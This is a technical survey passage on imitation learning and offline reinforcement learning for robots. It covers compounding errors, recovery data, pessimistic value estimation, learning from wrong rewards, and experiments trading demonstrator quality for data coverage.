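The argument holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies the case where it cannot, and so may be unable to stay on the expert's path. More recordings then cannot reduce the error rate below a certain level, and the learner has to act in the environment to find out which of its unavoidable errors compound. A linear function of 475 pixels almost certainly cannot steer exactly as a person does, which may partly explain why extra laps did not improve the kart's driving.

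The argument also assumes that a clone can match the expert's actions exactly. This is reasonable when the action is a choice between two buttons or among the words of a vocabulary. But a robot's joint angles are real numbers, and a clone will almost never match them exactly. From the first step, its actions differ slightly from the expert's, and the outcome depends on whether these differences shrink or grow.

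### Why continuous actions are harder

Suppose a deviation from the right path grows by 20% at each step unless the controller corrects it, as with a pole balanced on a fingertip. The expert never leaves the path, so the recordings contain no corrections and the clone has not learned which way to push. A 0.1 mm deviation grows to about 90 cm in 50 steps. This growth is exponential in the number of steps, which is far worse than quadratic.

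*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that no method can avoid exponential growth without further interaction if the environment may be unstable in this way. For discrete actions, in contrast, the growth is at most polynomial. Simple clones of simple experts can suffer exponential growth even in stable environments, where deviations fade on their own, because a clone that has learned the wrong reaction to a slight deviation can amplify it.

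Some remedies for distribution shift do not require an expert to repeatedly label the learner's mistakes. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives guarantees for two. In stable environments, the clone only needs to predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out without observing the environment again until it finishes, a practice called *action chunking*. The environment then has time to damp a deviation before the clone can react wrongly to it.

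Less forgiving environments require different data, which *noise injection* can provide. While the expert demonstrates, the system adds small random disturbances to the commands, and the expert has to correct for them. The recordings then include states slightly off the path, together with the actions that lead back. Consistent with this, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* shows that plain cloning avoids compounding errors if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out.

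Noise injection works only if the training data pair each disturbed state with the action the expert intended. If the data contained the disturbed commands instead, the clone would learn to jerk the arm at random.

### Wide data with bad actions

Noise injection and DAgger both give the learner examples of good actions in unusual states. Recordings of clumsy or mistaken people also contain unusual states, but often with bad actions, and a learner that purely imitates, without rewards, copies those actions too.

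Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ambient Diffusion Policy* with a robot that sorts red and blue blocks into two bins. They had 50 demonstrations of correct sorting and 200 in which the blocks went into the wrong bins but the grasping was still good. Each policy handled roughly 800 blocks.

| Training data | Blocks placed in any bin | Placed blocks in the right bin | Overall success |
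|---|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations only | 61.9% | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Wrong demonstrations only | 83.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Both, ordinary training | 87.2% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Both, Ambient Diffusion Policy | 95.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |

Adding the wrong demonstrations in the ordinary way made the robot better at handling blocks but much worse at the task. This happened even with the best weighting Wei and colleagues found, which gave the correct demonstrations 90% of the weight.

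Wei and colleagues' own method relies on how a *diffusion policy* produces a movement. The policy starts from random noise and gradually removes it, settling the overall plan while the noise is high and the fine details once it is low. They therefore used the wrong demonstrations only for training at low noise levels, where the policy learns how to grasp but not which bin to choose.

Bad actions are not always so harmful. In a maze task, Wei and colleagues combined 50 smooth paths with 5,000 jittery ones from a planning program that needs little compute. A policy trained on the smooth paths alone reached its goal 57.5% of the time. Ordinary training on both sets raised this to 99.4%, but made the movements about twice as jerky. The jittery paths covered far more of the maze and led to the right places, so their only fault was their jerkiness, which the success rate doesn't measure. Here the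 method did the reverse, using the jittery paths only at high noise levels. It matched the success rate of ordinary training while keeping the movements smooth.

The advantage of extra data also shrinks when good demonstrations are plentiful. In a real table-cleaning task, a policy trained on 50 good demonstrations completed 68.2% of the work. Ordinary training with a large, mixed collection of other robots' recordings added only two or three points, and Ambient Diffusion Policy did up to 12% better than ordinary training. With 150 good demonstrations, the policy completed 80.1% without any extra data. Each policy had only 20 trials, so small differences mean little.

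Demonstrations by ordinary people combine all these faults. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) compared two datasets for the same simulated tasks, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Six operators of varying skill recorded the robomimic data, and 15 lay users recorded Layman2. Each dataset has 300 demonstrations per task, with quality labels. Sojib and colleagues trained policies on all the data and then on only the half with the best labels.

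For policies that received the exact state of the scene, filtering out the worst half of the recordings changed little on the robomimic data. Success rose from 91% to 100% with the can and fell from 87% to 85% with the nut. On the lay users' data, success rose from 31% to 71% with the can and from 44% to 73% with the nut. Filtering can only have reduced the variety of states, so the bad actions in the lay users' recordings hurt the policies more than the extra states helped. The worst half of the robomimic recordings seems to have done little harm.

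Selecting demonstrations by smoothness worked even better than selecting them by quality label. Sojib and colleagues ranked the lay users' demonstrations by how much abrupt, back-and-forth movement they contained, without checking whether the task succeeded. Policies trained on the smoother half reached 86% and 79%. Five older adults also taught a real robot to open a microwave, giving 15 to 20 demonstrations each. Discarding the jerkiest 40% of each person's demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%.

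Sojib and colleagues also cite Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), who found that selecting more diverse data does not always improve imitation. One would expect this if the learner copies whatever else comes with the diversity.

A learner can also use poor recordings without copying them. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give every expert step a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0, and train a Q-function on both. Suppose an operator who was playing around happened to move the arm from beside a tipped cup to a position where an expert demonstration begins. That movement has a reward of 0, but it gets a high Q-value because it leads to states where rewards follow. Aimless movements that don't lead to such states get a low Q-value. The learner can thus learn to return to states the experts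 demonstrated, even from data that contain no deliberate recoveries.

Two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, which makes them hard to join. Huang and colleagues found that the Q-function was usually accurate near the data, but that the policy covered too narrow a range of actions to benefit from this. Their method, RISE, widens that range by making the policy treat nearby states alike.

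### Teaching recovery deliberately

Ordinary datasets contain little *recovery data*, meaning demonstrations that start in a faulty state and return to the task. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1% of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes. They set out to collect such data with a two-armed robot.

The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task while a person watches. When failure looks imminent, the person takes over and follows two rules:

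- Before carrying on with the task, the person moves the robot back to a familiar state, and only then completes the current subtask.
- The episode ends there, because any later states would result from a mixture of human and robot control, and the robot might not meet them when acting alone.

The robot's own actions enter the training data only if it completed the whole task without help. The data therefore pairs faulty states that the robot reached, as in DAgger, with the actions a person took in them.

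With 5 hours of such data, a robot hung a shirt on a hanger with a success rate of 78.3%. Earlier work on similar tasks had reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The robots and test conditions differed, so this comparison is rough. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that the method matched the performance of full demonstrations with at most half as much data. It also outperformed HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person takes over and just continues the task.

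Backing up gives an advantage over HG-DAgger even though it is not optimal behaviour, since it takes time and may undo progress. Hu and colleagues argue that it is easier to learn than finishing the job from an awkward position, because there are many acceptable states to return to and only a few ways to get a collar onto a hanger. It also allows repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot can always back up, it succeeds within four attempts 94% of the time. A demonstration can therefore help the learner even when it is far from optimal for the task.

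Their policy also uses action chunking: it predicts one second of movement and executes the first half before taking a new observation. The experiments do not show how much chunking contributes to the robot's reliability, but all the variants they compared used the same kind of policy, so chunking does not explain the differences between datasets.

A simulator can supply examples of recovery without a person demonstrating them. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, started from one demonstration of a two-armed robot turning a large cardboard box. They varied the movements in simulation and kept only the runs that succeeded. Of those, they favoured runs that strayed far enough from the demonstration to be informative but not so far that recovery became unlikely, and removed near-duplicates.

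On the hardest rotation, the resulting policy succeeded 93% of the time in simulation and 82% on the real robot. A policy trained on copies of the demonstration adapted to different box positions succeeded 38% and 35% of the time, respectively. When near-duplicates were kept, adding data did not reliably help, because most of the new runs repeated the same few solutions. Dai and colleagues note that their method explores only the neighbourhood of the original demonstration, so it would inherit a poor strategy from that demonstration.

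### Which states need accurate copying

The constant u in DAgger's bound is the cost of a wrong action in the worst state. In most states the cost is lower. An arm reaching for a cup can follow a slightly crooked path without harm, but the same error just before the grasp can knock the cup over. A learner with limited accuracy should therefore be most accurate where errors do the most harm.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure this cost state by state. They keep a cloned policy fixed and train an adversary that adds small disturbances to its actions in order to make it fail. A second network, Q̄, learns to estimate how likely failure is after a given action. The *criticality* of a state is the largest increase in this estimate that a small disturbance δ to the expert's action π_E(s) can cause:

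$$C(s)=\max_{\delta}\;\bar Q\big(s,\pi_E(s)+\delta\big)-\bar Q\big(s,\pi_E(s)\big)$$

In a task where a robot picks up a hammer, criticality peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was still lining up with the handle.

Ciftci and colleagues then trained new clones with more weight on critical states. Across four simulated tasks, this raised average success from 48.5% to 61.5% with the same demonstrations. Training on only a quarter of the recorded states, chosen by criticality, gave 54.0%, better than ordinary cloning on all the states. Simple substitutes for criticality did badly, and weighting states by how close the gripper was to the object reduced average success to 2%, presumably because the rest of the task got too little weight.

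On a real robot, weighting by criticality raised success from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. With 25 trials per policy, chance could explain the improvement in stacking, but the improvement in hanging tape is less likely to be due to chance.

The exception in simulation was peg insertion, where success stayed at about 25%. Ciftci and colleagues attribute this to the original clone already being fairly accurate in the critical states. Weighting can only redistribute a learner's accuracy among the recorded states, so it cannot add a recovery that nobody demonstrated.

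## Pessimism about what the data do not show

Unlike a policy trained by behavior cloning, a learner that observes rewards can tell a demonstrator's good actions from the bad ones, so it may outperform all its demonstrators. But it can go wrong because it ranks actions by estimated value, and the highest estimate is often for an action that the data barely cover.

### A single choice

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the data contain 900 trials of option A, with a mean reward of 0.60, and 4 trials of option B, with a mean of 0.75. A learner that compares only the means picks B on the basis of only four trials.

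Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse the *lower-confidence-bound algorithm*, which works as follows:

1. For each option a, count the trials n(a) and compute the mean reward.
2. Compute a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials grows:

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}}$$

3. Subtract the penalty from the mean to get a lower bound.
4. Pick the option with the highest lower bound.

The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true value. The number δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.045 for A and 0.68 for B. The lower bounds are then about 0.55 and 0.07, so the learner picks A. If B kept its mean of 0.75, it would overtake A after 49 trials. (Rashidinejad and colleagues also divide δ among the options, so that all the bounds hold at once. This lowers B's bound to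 about 0.01.)

The guarantee assumes that each option a has a true mean within b(a) of its estimate. The chosen option's true mean is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the best option, a\*. The lower bound of a\* is at most 2b(a\*) below its true mean, so the loss is at most 2b(a\*). This bound depends only on how often the data contain the best option, however many other options there are and however badly the data cover them. The same reasoning applies to any other option, so the learner does nearly as well as any option with plenty of data.

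Without the penalty, a learner can choose badly because of rarely tried options, even when the data are good. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If the data contain ten of these other options, tried once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gave 1. A learner that chooses the option with the highest observed mean will then pick one of these and lose 0.25 on average compared with the best option. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that such a learner's average loss can be close to 0.3 at any sample size from 500 upwards, even when over 90% of the data show the best option.

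The same data determine which option looks best and how wrong its estimate is, so the option that looks best tends to be one whose value is overestimated. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this *spurious correlation*. If 100 options are all worth 0 and the data contain one trial of each, with noise of standard deviation 1, each estimate on its own is unbiased, but the highest is about 2.5 on average.

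### Many steps

The usual update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, so over many steps an overestimate spreads to the states before it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that an unrecorded action may have the highest Q-value only because its arbitrary starting value was high, and that no recorded reward ever corrects that value.

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, pessimistic value iteration, prevents this. For a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, it works backwards from the end:

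1. Set the value of every state after the last step to 0.
2. At step h, estimate for each state-action pair the average of its reward plus the value of the next state.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s,a), which is large where there are few data.
4. If the result is below 0, raise it to 0. If it exceeds the number of steps left, lower it to that number.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and use that result as the state's value. Then move to step h − 1.

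Each step's value is calculated from the value of the next step, so a penalty also lowers the values of earlier steps. Suppose many recordings show an arm pushing a cup towards the edge of the table, but few show what happens at the edge. The push gets a low value even though it is well recorded, because it leads to the penalized states at the edge.

If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

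$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the *optimal* policy would visit. Jin and colleagues derive this by splitting the loss into errors along the learned policy's path and errors along the optimal path. Errors along the learned policy's path are the dangerous ones, because the learner used the estimates to choose that path. But subtracting the penalty keeps the learner from overestimating, so these errors cannot add to the loss. Along the optimal path, the learner underestimates by at most 2Γ_h at each step, which gives the bound.

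In the ten-choice task with final mistakes, the bound depends on the demonstrator. If penalties are proportional to one over the square root of the number of recordings, the demonstrator who errs 10% of the time needs about 1.8 times as many recordings as an optimal one to give the same bound. The random demonstrator needs about 110 times as many, because the later correct choices are so rare in its recordings.

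The bound holds for any coverage, although poor coverage makes it large. It also holds if the demonstrator's policy changes, as when an operator improves with practice or switches methods halfway, provided the recorded rewards and transitions come from the real task. Jin and colleagues point out that the learner can outperform its demonstrator because frequent mistakes do no harm in themselves. With enough of the half-optimal, half-random recordings of the ten-choice task, a pessimistic learner makes all ten choices correctly, whereas a clone does so only half the time.

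Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than a factor that depends on d and H. This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound of Wang and colleagues, who assumed only that the values were linear, a much weaker assumption than linear transitions.

### How much a better demonstrator saves

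How much data does a learner save if its demonstrator is good? Rashidinejad and colleagues answer this most precisely for *contextual bandits*, tasks with many states but only one decision per run, such as choosing a grip for each of 100 kinds of cup. With S states, N samples and single-policy concentrability C\*, the expected loss of the lower-confidence-bound algorithm is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^{*}-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}$$

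apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can achieve a better order in the worst case.

The second term comes from states where the best action never appears in the data. With an optimal demonstrator, it is the only source of loss, because every recorded action is right and the learner needs to see only one in each state. The first term appears when the demonstrator makes mistakes. The learner must then compare average rewards to identify the mistakes, and the error of an average shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

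For 100 states and a loss of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

| C\* | How often the demonstrator is right | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | 10,000 |
| 1.01 | 99% | 26,000 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 120,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 million |
| 10 | 10% | 9 million |

The middle column assumes that the demonstrator is equally reliable in every state. Raising the demonstrator's error rate from zero to 9% multiplies the data needed by about 12, a larger factor than raising it from 9% to 50%. This is a strong argument for demonstrator optimality when samples are scarce.

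But poor demonstrators can still suffice, because for any finite C\*, the loss goes to zero as the amount of data grows. An operator who picks between two grips at random has a C\* of 2, and a million of that operator's attempts are as useful for learning as 10,000 perfect ones. The million attempts are cheaper if each costs less than a hundredth as much as an expert's.

Copying the most frequent action in each state does not have this property. For any C\* between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which that rule loses at least C\* − 1 however much data it has. In this problem, the demonstrator is perfect in most states but wrong at least half the time in the rest. The rule filters out occasional errors but copies any error that the demonstrator makes most of the time. A learner that uses rewards can correct these errors, provided the data sometimes show the right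 action.

Pessimism isn't always the best use of good data. When there is only one state and the demonstrator is right more than half the time, the majority rule, which picks the demonstrator's most frequent choice, works extremely well. With 100 trials and a demonstrator who is right 80% of the time, its chance of picking the wrong option is below one in a billion. The guarantee for the lower-confidence-bound algorithm improves only with the square root of the number of trials. A very large penalty would turn that algorithm into the majority rule, but it would then do badly with poor demonstrators. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting is optimal for both good and poor demonstrators.

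For tasks with many steps, their algorithm's guarantees fall short of what is possible. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts the best possible number of runs at about H³SC\*/ε², where ε is the tolerated loss, and credits the result to *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). With 100 states (S), ten steps (H), a C\* of 2 and a tolerated loss of 0.1 out of a possible 10, the formula gives 20 million runs, ignoring constant factors.

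### When rewards help even with expert data

If the demonstrations are already good, one might expect cloning to be enough. Kumar and colleagues compare it with pessimistic offline reinforcement learning in tasks where the total reward of a run is at most 1, as when a robot succeeds or fails once. With an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), and ignoring logarithms, their bounds on the loss are:

| Method | Bound on the loss |
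|---|---|
| Cloning | (C\* − 1)H/2 + SH/N |
| Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning | √(C\*SH/N) + C\*SH/N |

More data never reduce the first term for cloning. With H = 100 and a C\* of only 1.01, that term is 0.5, half of the available reward.

When C\* is exactly 1, the two methods tie in the worst case, so knowing the rewards adds nothing to perfect demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee a loss below the order of SH/N. All the loss comes from states missing from the data, where both methods can only guess.

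Even when every recorded action was optimal, C\* exceeds 1 if, for example, the cups start in different places when the robot goes to work than they did in the recordings.

Offline reinforcement learning can also match or beat cloning on a task with few *critical states*, meaning states where only a few actions are good enough, such as a narrow doorway. In a wide hall, a learner can use rewards to find any of the many good-enough directions, while a clone tries to reproduce the ones the demonstrator took. Kumar and colleagues prove that an offline reinforcement learning algorithm can match or beat cloning if every policy spends at most 1/H of its time in critical states, or about one step per run. However, the proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state at least some minimum number of times. A flawless demonstrator would not supply such data, so the result concerns demonstrators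 who visit the right states and vary their actions there.

Results in small grid mazes with 100 cells matched the theory. Cloning did best on optimal data, and offline reinforcement learning did much better when the starting positions differed or the data included random behaviour.

In larger tasks, Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm that trains the Q-function to give low values to unrecorded actions. These are some of the success rates on expert data:

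| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% |
| Robot arm: close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% |
| Medium maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Robot hand: hammer | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Robot hand: door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |

Across 11 comparisons, untuned CQL beat cloning once and tuned CQL beat it eight times. The tuning used no new interaction with the task. Several of the differences are within the margin of error, but the robot-arm differences are not. The comparison also favours cloning somewhat, because Kumar and colleagues reported cloning's best result from any point in training. Anyone who switches from cloning to offline reinforcement learning without careful tuning will probably still do worse.

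As with the pick-and-place task, changing the data made a larger difference than changing the algorithm. On the two robot-arm tasks in the table, CQL reached 92.4% and 90.3% when trained on an equal amount of noisy expert data. On seven Atari games, it also did significantly better with noisy expert data than cloning did with expert data. Kumar and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. If the data adequately cover everything the optimal policy visits often, the guaranteed bound on loss grows with the square root of H, whereas for cloning it grows in proportion to H. The noise in the robot-arm tasks came from random disturbances to a scripted expert, so these results may not carry over to teachers with mistaken beliefs.

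There are also simpler ways to use rewards. A learner can copy only the most successful recordings, but this discards the useful parts of failed ones. It can also estimate the demonstrator's Q-function and use it to improve on the demonstrator once. On the Atari games, this second method did significantly worse than CQL with the same noisy data, even though Kumar and colleagues tuned it by letting it play. A single improvement is often not enough when the best policy has to combine parts of many runs.

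### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

So far the recorded rewards have been correct, but people also make mistakes when they specify rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimistic learners often behave well even when the reward they maximize is wrong.

They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on standard datasets, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. One task is to make a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, move forward as fast as possible without falling. The walker is similar but has two legs. This is how many steps the robots lasted, out of at most 1,000, with a strongly pessimistic algorithm called ATAC:

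| | Hopper, random data | Hopper, mediocre data | Walker, mediocre data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recordings themselves | 22 | 457 | 840 |
| Cloning | 93 | 541 | 895 |
| True reward | 79 | 808 | 977 |
| True reward, falls removed | 567 | 840 | 990 |
| Zero reward, falls removed | 714 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reversed reward, falls removed | 959 | 998 | 1,000 |

The reversed reward penalizes staying upright and moving forward, yet the robots moved well and stayed up much longer than those in the recordings. On these datasets, policies trained on wrong rewards generally scored well on the true reward, and in a few cases they scored better than policies trained on the true reward.

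Two details of the experiment help explain this result. For the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the recorded moments at which the robot fell, so falling took the robot into states the data did not cover. The result for the true reward shows that this deletion explains much of the improvement in the first column. They also used the true score in trial runs to choose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and each wrong reward, so the true reward partly influenced the results even though the algorithm was never given it.

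#### Why it works

Pessimism gives low values to actions that lead out of the data, even if they do so only many steps later. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximizing whatever reward it is given while staying within the recorded states and actions for the whole run. They call this the *survival instinct*. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, the choice of reward has little effect on how well the learner performs.

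A small grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal, illustrates this. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava and otherwise ran until a time limit. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The pessimistic algorithm treats the end of a short recording as the worst possible outcome, so it looks for a way to continue indefinitely, which is possible only by reaching the key. It reached the key with all three wrong rewards. Behavior cloning on the same data failed because it copied one action at a time, and some of those actions led to places where recordings stopped.

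Li and colleagues call data *positively biased* when staying within them implies good behaviour. Data from an optimal policy are a perfect example, because staying within them requires acting optimally. A single-policy concentrability of 1 therefore protects against a wrong reward as well as reducing the number of samples needed. In theory, though, this protection is fragile. If a demonstrator takes a terrible action once in a thousand steps, that action is in the data, and a learner trained on a wrong reward may come to favour it, whereas a clone would take it only once in a thousand steps.

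#### Narrow coverage as a safeguard

The effect disappeared when the data contained many ways to survive. A third simulated robot, the half-cheetah, cannot fall, and all its recordings last 1,000 steps. Its policies trained with wrong rewards were usually no better than clones. Where the recordings ranged from useless to nearly expert, performance fell as the rewards became more wrong. The hopper and walker also did worse with wrong rewards than with the true one when their data came from a mixture of policies. Wider coverage raises the best result a learner can reach with a correct reward, but it also gives a learner with a wrong reward more behaviors to choose from.

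Narrow coverage can therefore protect against a mistake in the reward if someone has made sure that everything in the data is acceptable. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets for simulated vehicles with safety rules. They deleted every recorded step that broke a rule, then trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. For one vehicle, ATAC did better than the best specialized method on the first button-pressing task, with a normalized safety cost of 0.82 compared with 1.35, but worse on the harder of two circling tasks, with 4.45 compared with 1.05. Deleting the bad steps does not guarantee that the learner can find a long path through the remaining data.

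The safeguard can also depend on how people label the recordings. On 15 robot-arm tasks, two strongly pessimistic algorithms with wrong rewards generally matched or beat cloning. For these tests, Li and colleagues had changed the environment so that a run ended with a success marker once the arm reached its goal. In the original environment, every run lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, and the data generally have no such bias.

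The same mechanism makes bad habits in the data hard to correct. If every recording shows an operator gripping cups by the rim, a pessimistic learner will grip them that way too, even after someone adds a correct penalty for spills. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset may also persist after relabelling with a different reward. A data collector who relies on narrow coverage trusts the demonstrators' judgement instead of the reward designer's.

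### What pessimism costs

Pessimism can also lead a learner to reject the best option. If option B really is worth 0.75, choosing A loses 0.15 every time. Steier notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high. Learners that can collect new data do the opposite, adding a bonus for uncertainty. Such a learner would try B and soon find out whether the four good trials were luck. An offline learner can't run this test. If it keeps choosing A and its later datasets record only its own behaviour, B will still have four trials however long the system runs.

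How much the learner gives up depends on the penalty. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties based on Hoeffding's inequality overly pessimistic, because they allow for the largest possible variance in outcomes. Bernstein-style penalties, which use the observed variance, are smaller where outcomes are predictable. For example, if A's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.1, such a penalty would be about 0.02 instead of 0.045. It would not help for B, because a variance estimated from B's four trials is unreliable.

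Explicit safety limits raise a different difficulty. Suppose a robot must keep its average grip force below some limit. A common method penalizes the policy for exceeding the limit and adjusts the penalty during training. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, explain that this requires accurate estimates of the force used by every intermediate policy, including policies that the data do not cover. A low estimate of the reward is enough to steer a learner away from such policies, but it doesn't measure how much force they use. Ko and colleagues avoid evaluating these policies by assigning weights to the recorded state-action pairs and optimizing the policy together with those weights. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only one optimal policy, but it also requires stronger assumptions about the value functions.

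Despite these drawbacks, researchers still build on pessimism. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a pessimistic auxiliary policy improves other offline methods on standard benchmarks. Such gains call for some caution, since Li and colleagues found that an algorithm can do well on some of these benchmarks without using the reward. They propose also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to measure how much of its score comes from staying within the data.

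## Experiments that trade optimality for coverage

In theory, an optimal demonstrator is better when samples are scarce, but this result rests on worst-case rates. A learner trained on noisy data has to sort good actions from bad, yet it may still outperform one trained on clean data, which can act badly in unfamiliar states. Several groups have measured this trade-off in simulation by varying the training data.

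### Experts with noisy actions

Park and colleagues varied the noise in their experts' actions on two tasks. In one, a four-legged robot has to walk between any two positions in a maze, and in the other, a robot hand manipulates a pen. They trained eight agents for each combination of settings. Performance generally improved as coverage widened, even though the recorded actions got worse.

All the agents used *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which estimates a state's value from the recorded actions alone, so it doesn't have to guess the values of unrecorded ones. It penalizes estimates that are too low more heavily than estimates that are too high, so bad actions in the data lower the estimate only slightly. Suppose the data contain two actions in a state equally often, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. With the nine-to-one weighting used in the maze, the state's estimated value is 0.9.

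The agent then has to turn these values into a policy, and its performance depends heavily on the method it uses. A common one, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), clones the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high values. The weights are exponential, so one action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 actions with a weight of e², and the policy may overfit to a few examples. An alternative, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy's actions towards higher values, with a penalty for departing from the recorded ones. Park and colleagues found it at least as good as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. With the same IQL values for a simulated walking robot, AWR scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191. In the maze, AWR also failed to make full use of the values when data were scarce, so a learner that uses a poor method to turn values into a policy may gain less from wide coverage.

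#### Where the errors are

To explain why coverage helped, Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions were from those of an expert:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^{*}(s))^{2}\big]$$

They computed this average over three sets of states:

- **Training error** uses the states in the training data.
- **Validation error** uses states from recordings of the same kind that they had held back.
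- **Evaluation error** uses the states that the policy visits when it acts by itself.

Agents trained offline on six tasks and then continued learning by acting in the environment. In many of the tasks, only the evaluation error, measured on states the policy visits, fell. Training and validation errors often stayed flat while performance improved, and evaluation error was the best predictor of performance. One would expect the largest improvement on the states the policy visits, since new experience comes from them. It is more informative that the agents could improve so much without getting any better on the recorded states. They had apparently already learned most of what they could about those states, and wider data helped by making more of the states they encountered familiar.

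Evaluation error is an imperfect measure because it counts a policy as wrong for taking a different route from the expert's, even if the route is equally good. Other changes besides adding data can also reduce it. Park and colleagues cloned a policy for the maze after re-encoding the robot's position without changing the information it contained. Performance rose substantially and evaluation error fell, while training and validation errors stayed nearly the same. They also tried nudging each action towards a higher estimated value while the agent was acting, which improved results on many tasks without new data.

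#### Limits of the test

Two tasks are limited evidence, and the maze suits wide data particularly well because the agent must be able to reach any position. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), who introduced the *OGBench* test tasks for such agents, point out that joining parts of different recordings is useful in this setting even if every recording is optimal. An agent that only has to reach one place has less to gain from this.

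The noise was also a mild imperfection because the experts kept correcting for it, which people with mistaken beliefs would not do. The rewards were correct too, so the learner could identify the bad actions. Park and colleagues recommend putting coverage ahead of optimality, particularly around the states that the optimal policy is likely to visit, which is narrower advice than collecting varied data.

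### Measuring coverage and quality separately

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer et al., 2021) scores each dataset separately for quality and coverage. *Trajectory quality* is the average return of the dataset's trajectories, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy found in training scores 1. *State-action coverage* (SACo) is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size.

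They generated data in five ways for each of six small, deterministic environments: from a random policy, an expert, an expert that acted at random 20% of the time, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data, and everything an agent had recorded while learning the task. They did this five times, producing 150 datasets. They then trained each of nine algorithms five times on every dataset, for 6,750 runs in total.

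The best data depended on the learning algorithm. Cloning did well only when quality was high, and then it rivalled the best offline reinforcement learning. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and their variants, which have no safeguard against overestimating unrecorded actions, needed high coverage. Algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour did well when either quality or coverage was high, or when both were moderate. Data recorded while an agent was learning balanced the two well and produced strong results across algorithms.

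*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) describes a similar split. DQN was unreliable on high-quality data that lacked coverage, and improved substantially once the experimenters enforced coverage. Conservative Q-learning, which is pessimistic, learned from high-quality data even without enforced coverage and gained little when it was added. Pessimism can therefore partly replace coverage when the demonstrator is good.

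SACo is a much cruder measure than the concentrability coefficient because it ignores which state-action pairs the optimal policy visits and how often each pair appears in the data. In the ten-choice task with final mistakes, an optimal demonstrator records ten distinct pairs, while a large enough random dataset contains all 20. Relative to the random dataset, SACo is 0.5 for the optimal demonstrator and 1 for the random one, whereas C\* is 1 for the optimal demonstrator and 1,024 for the random one.

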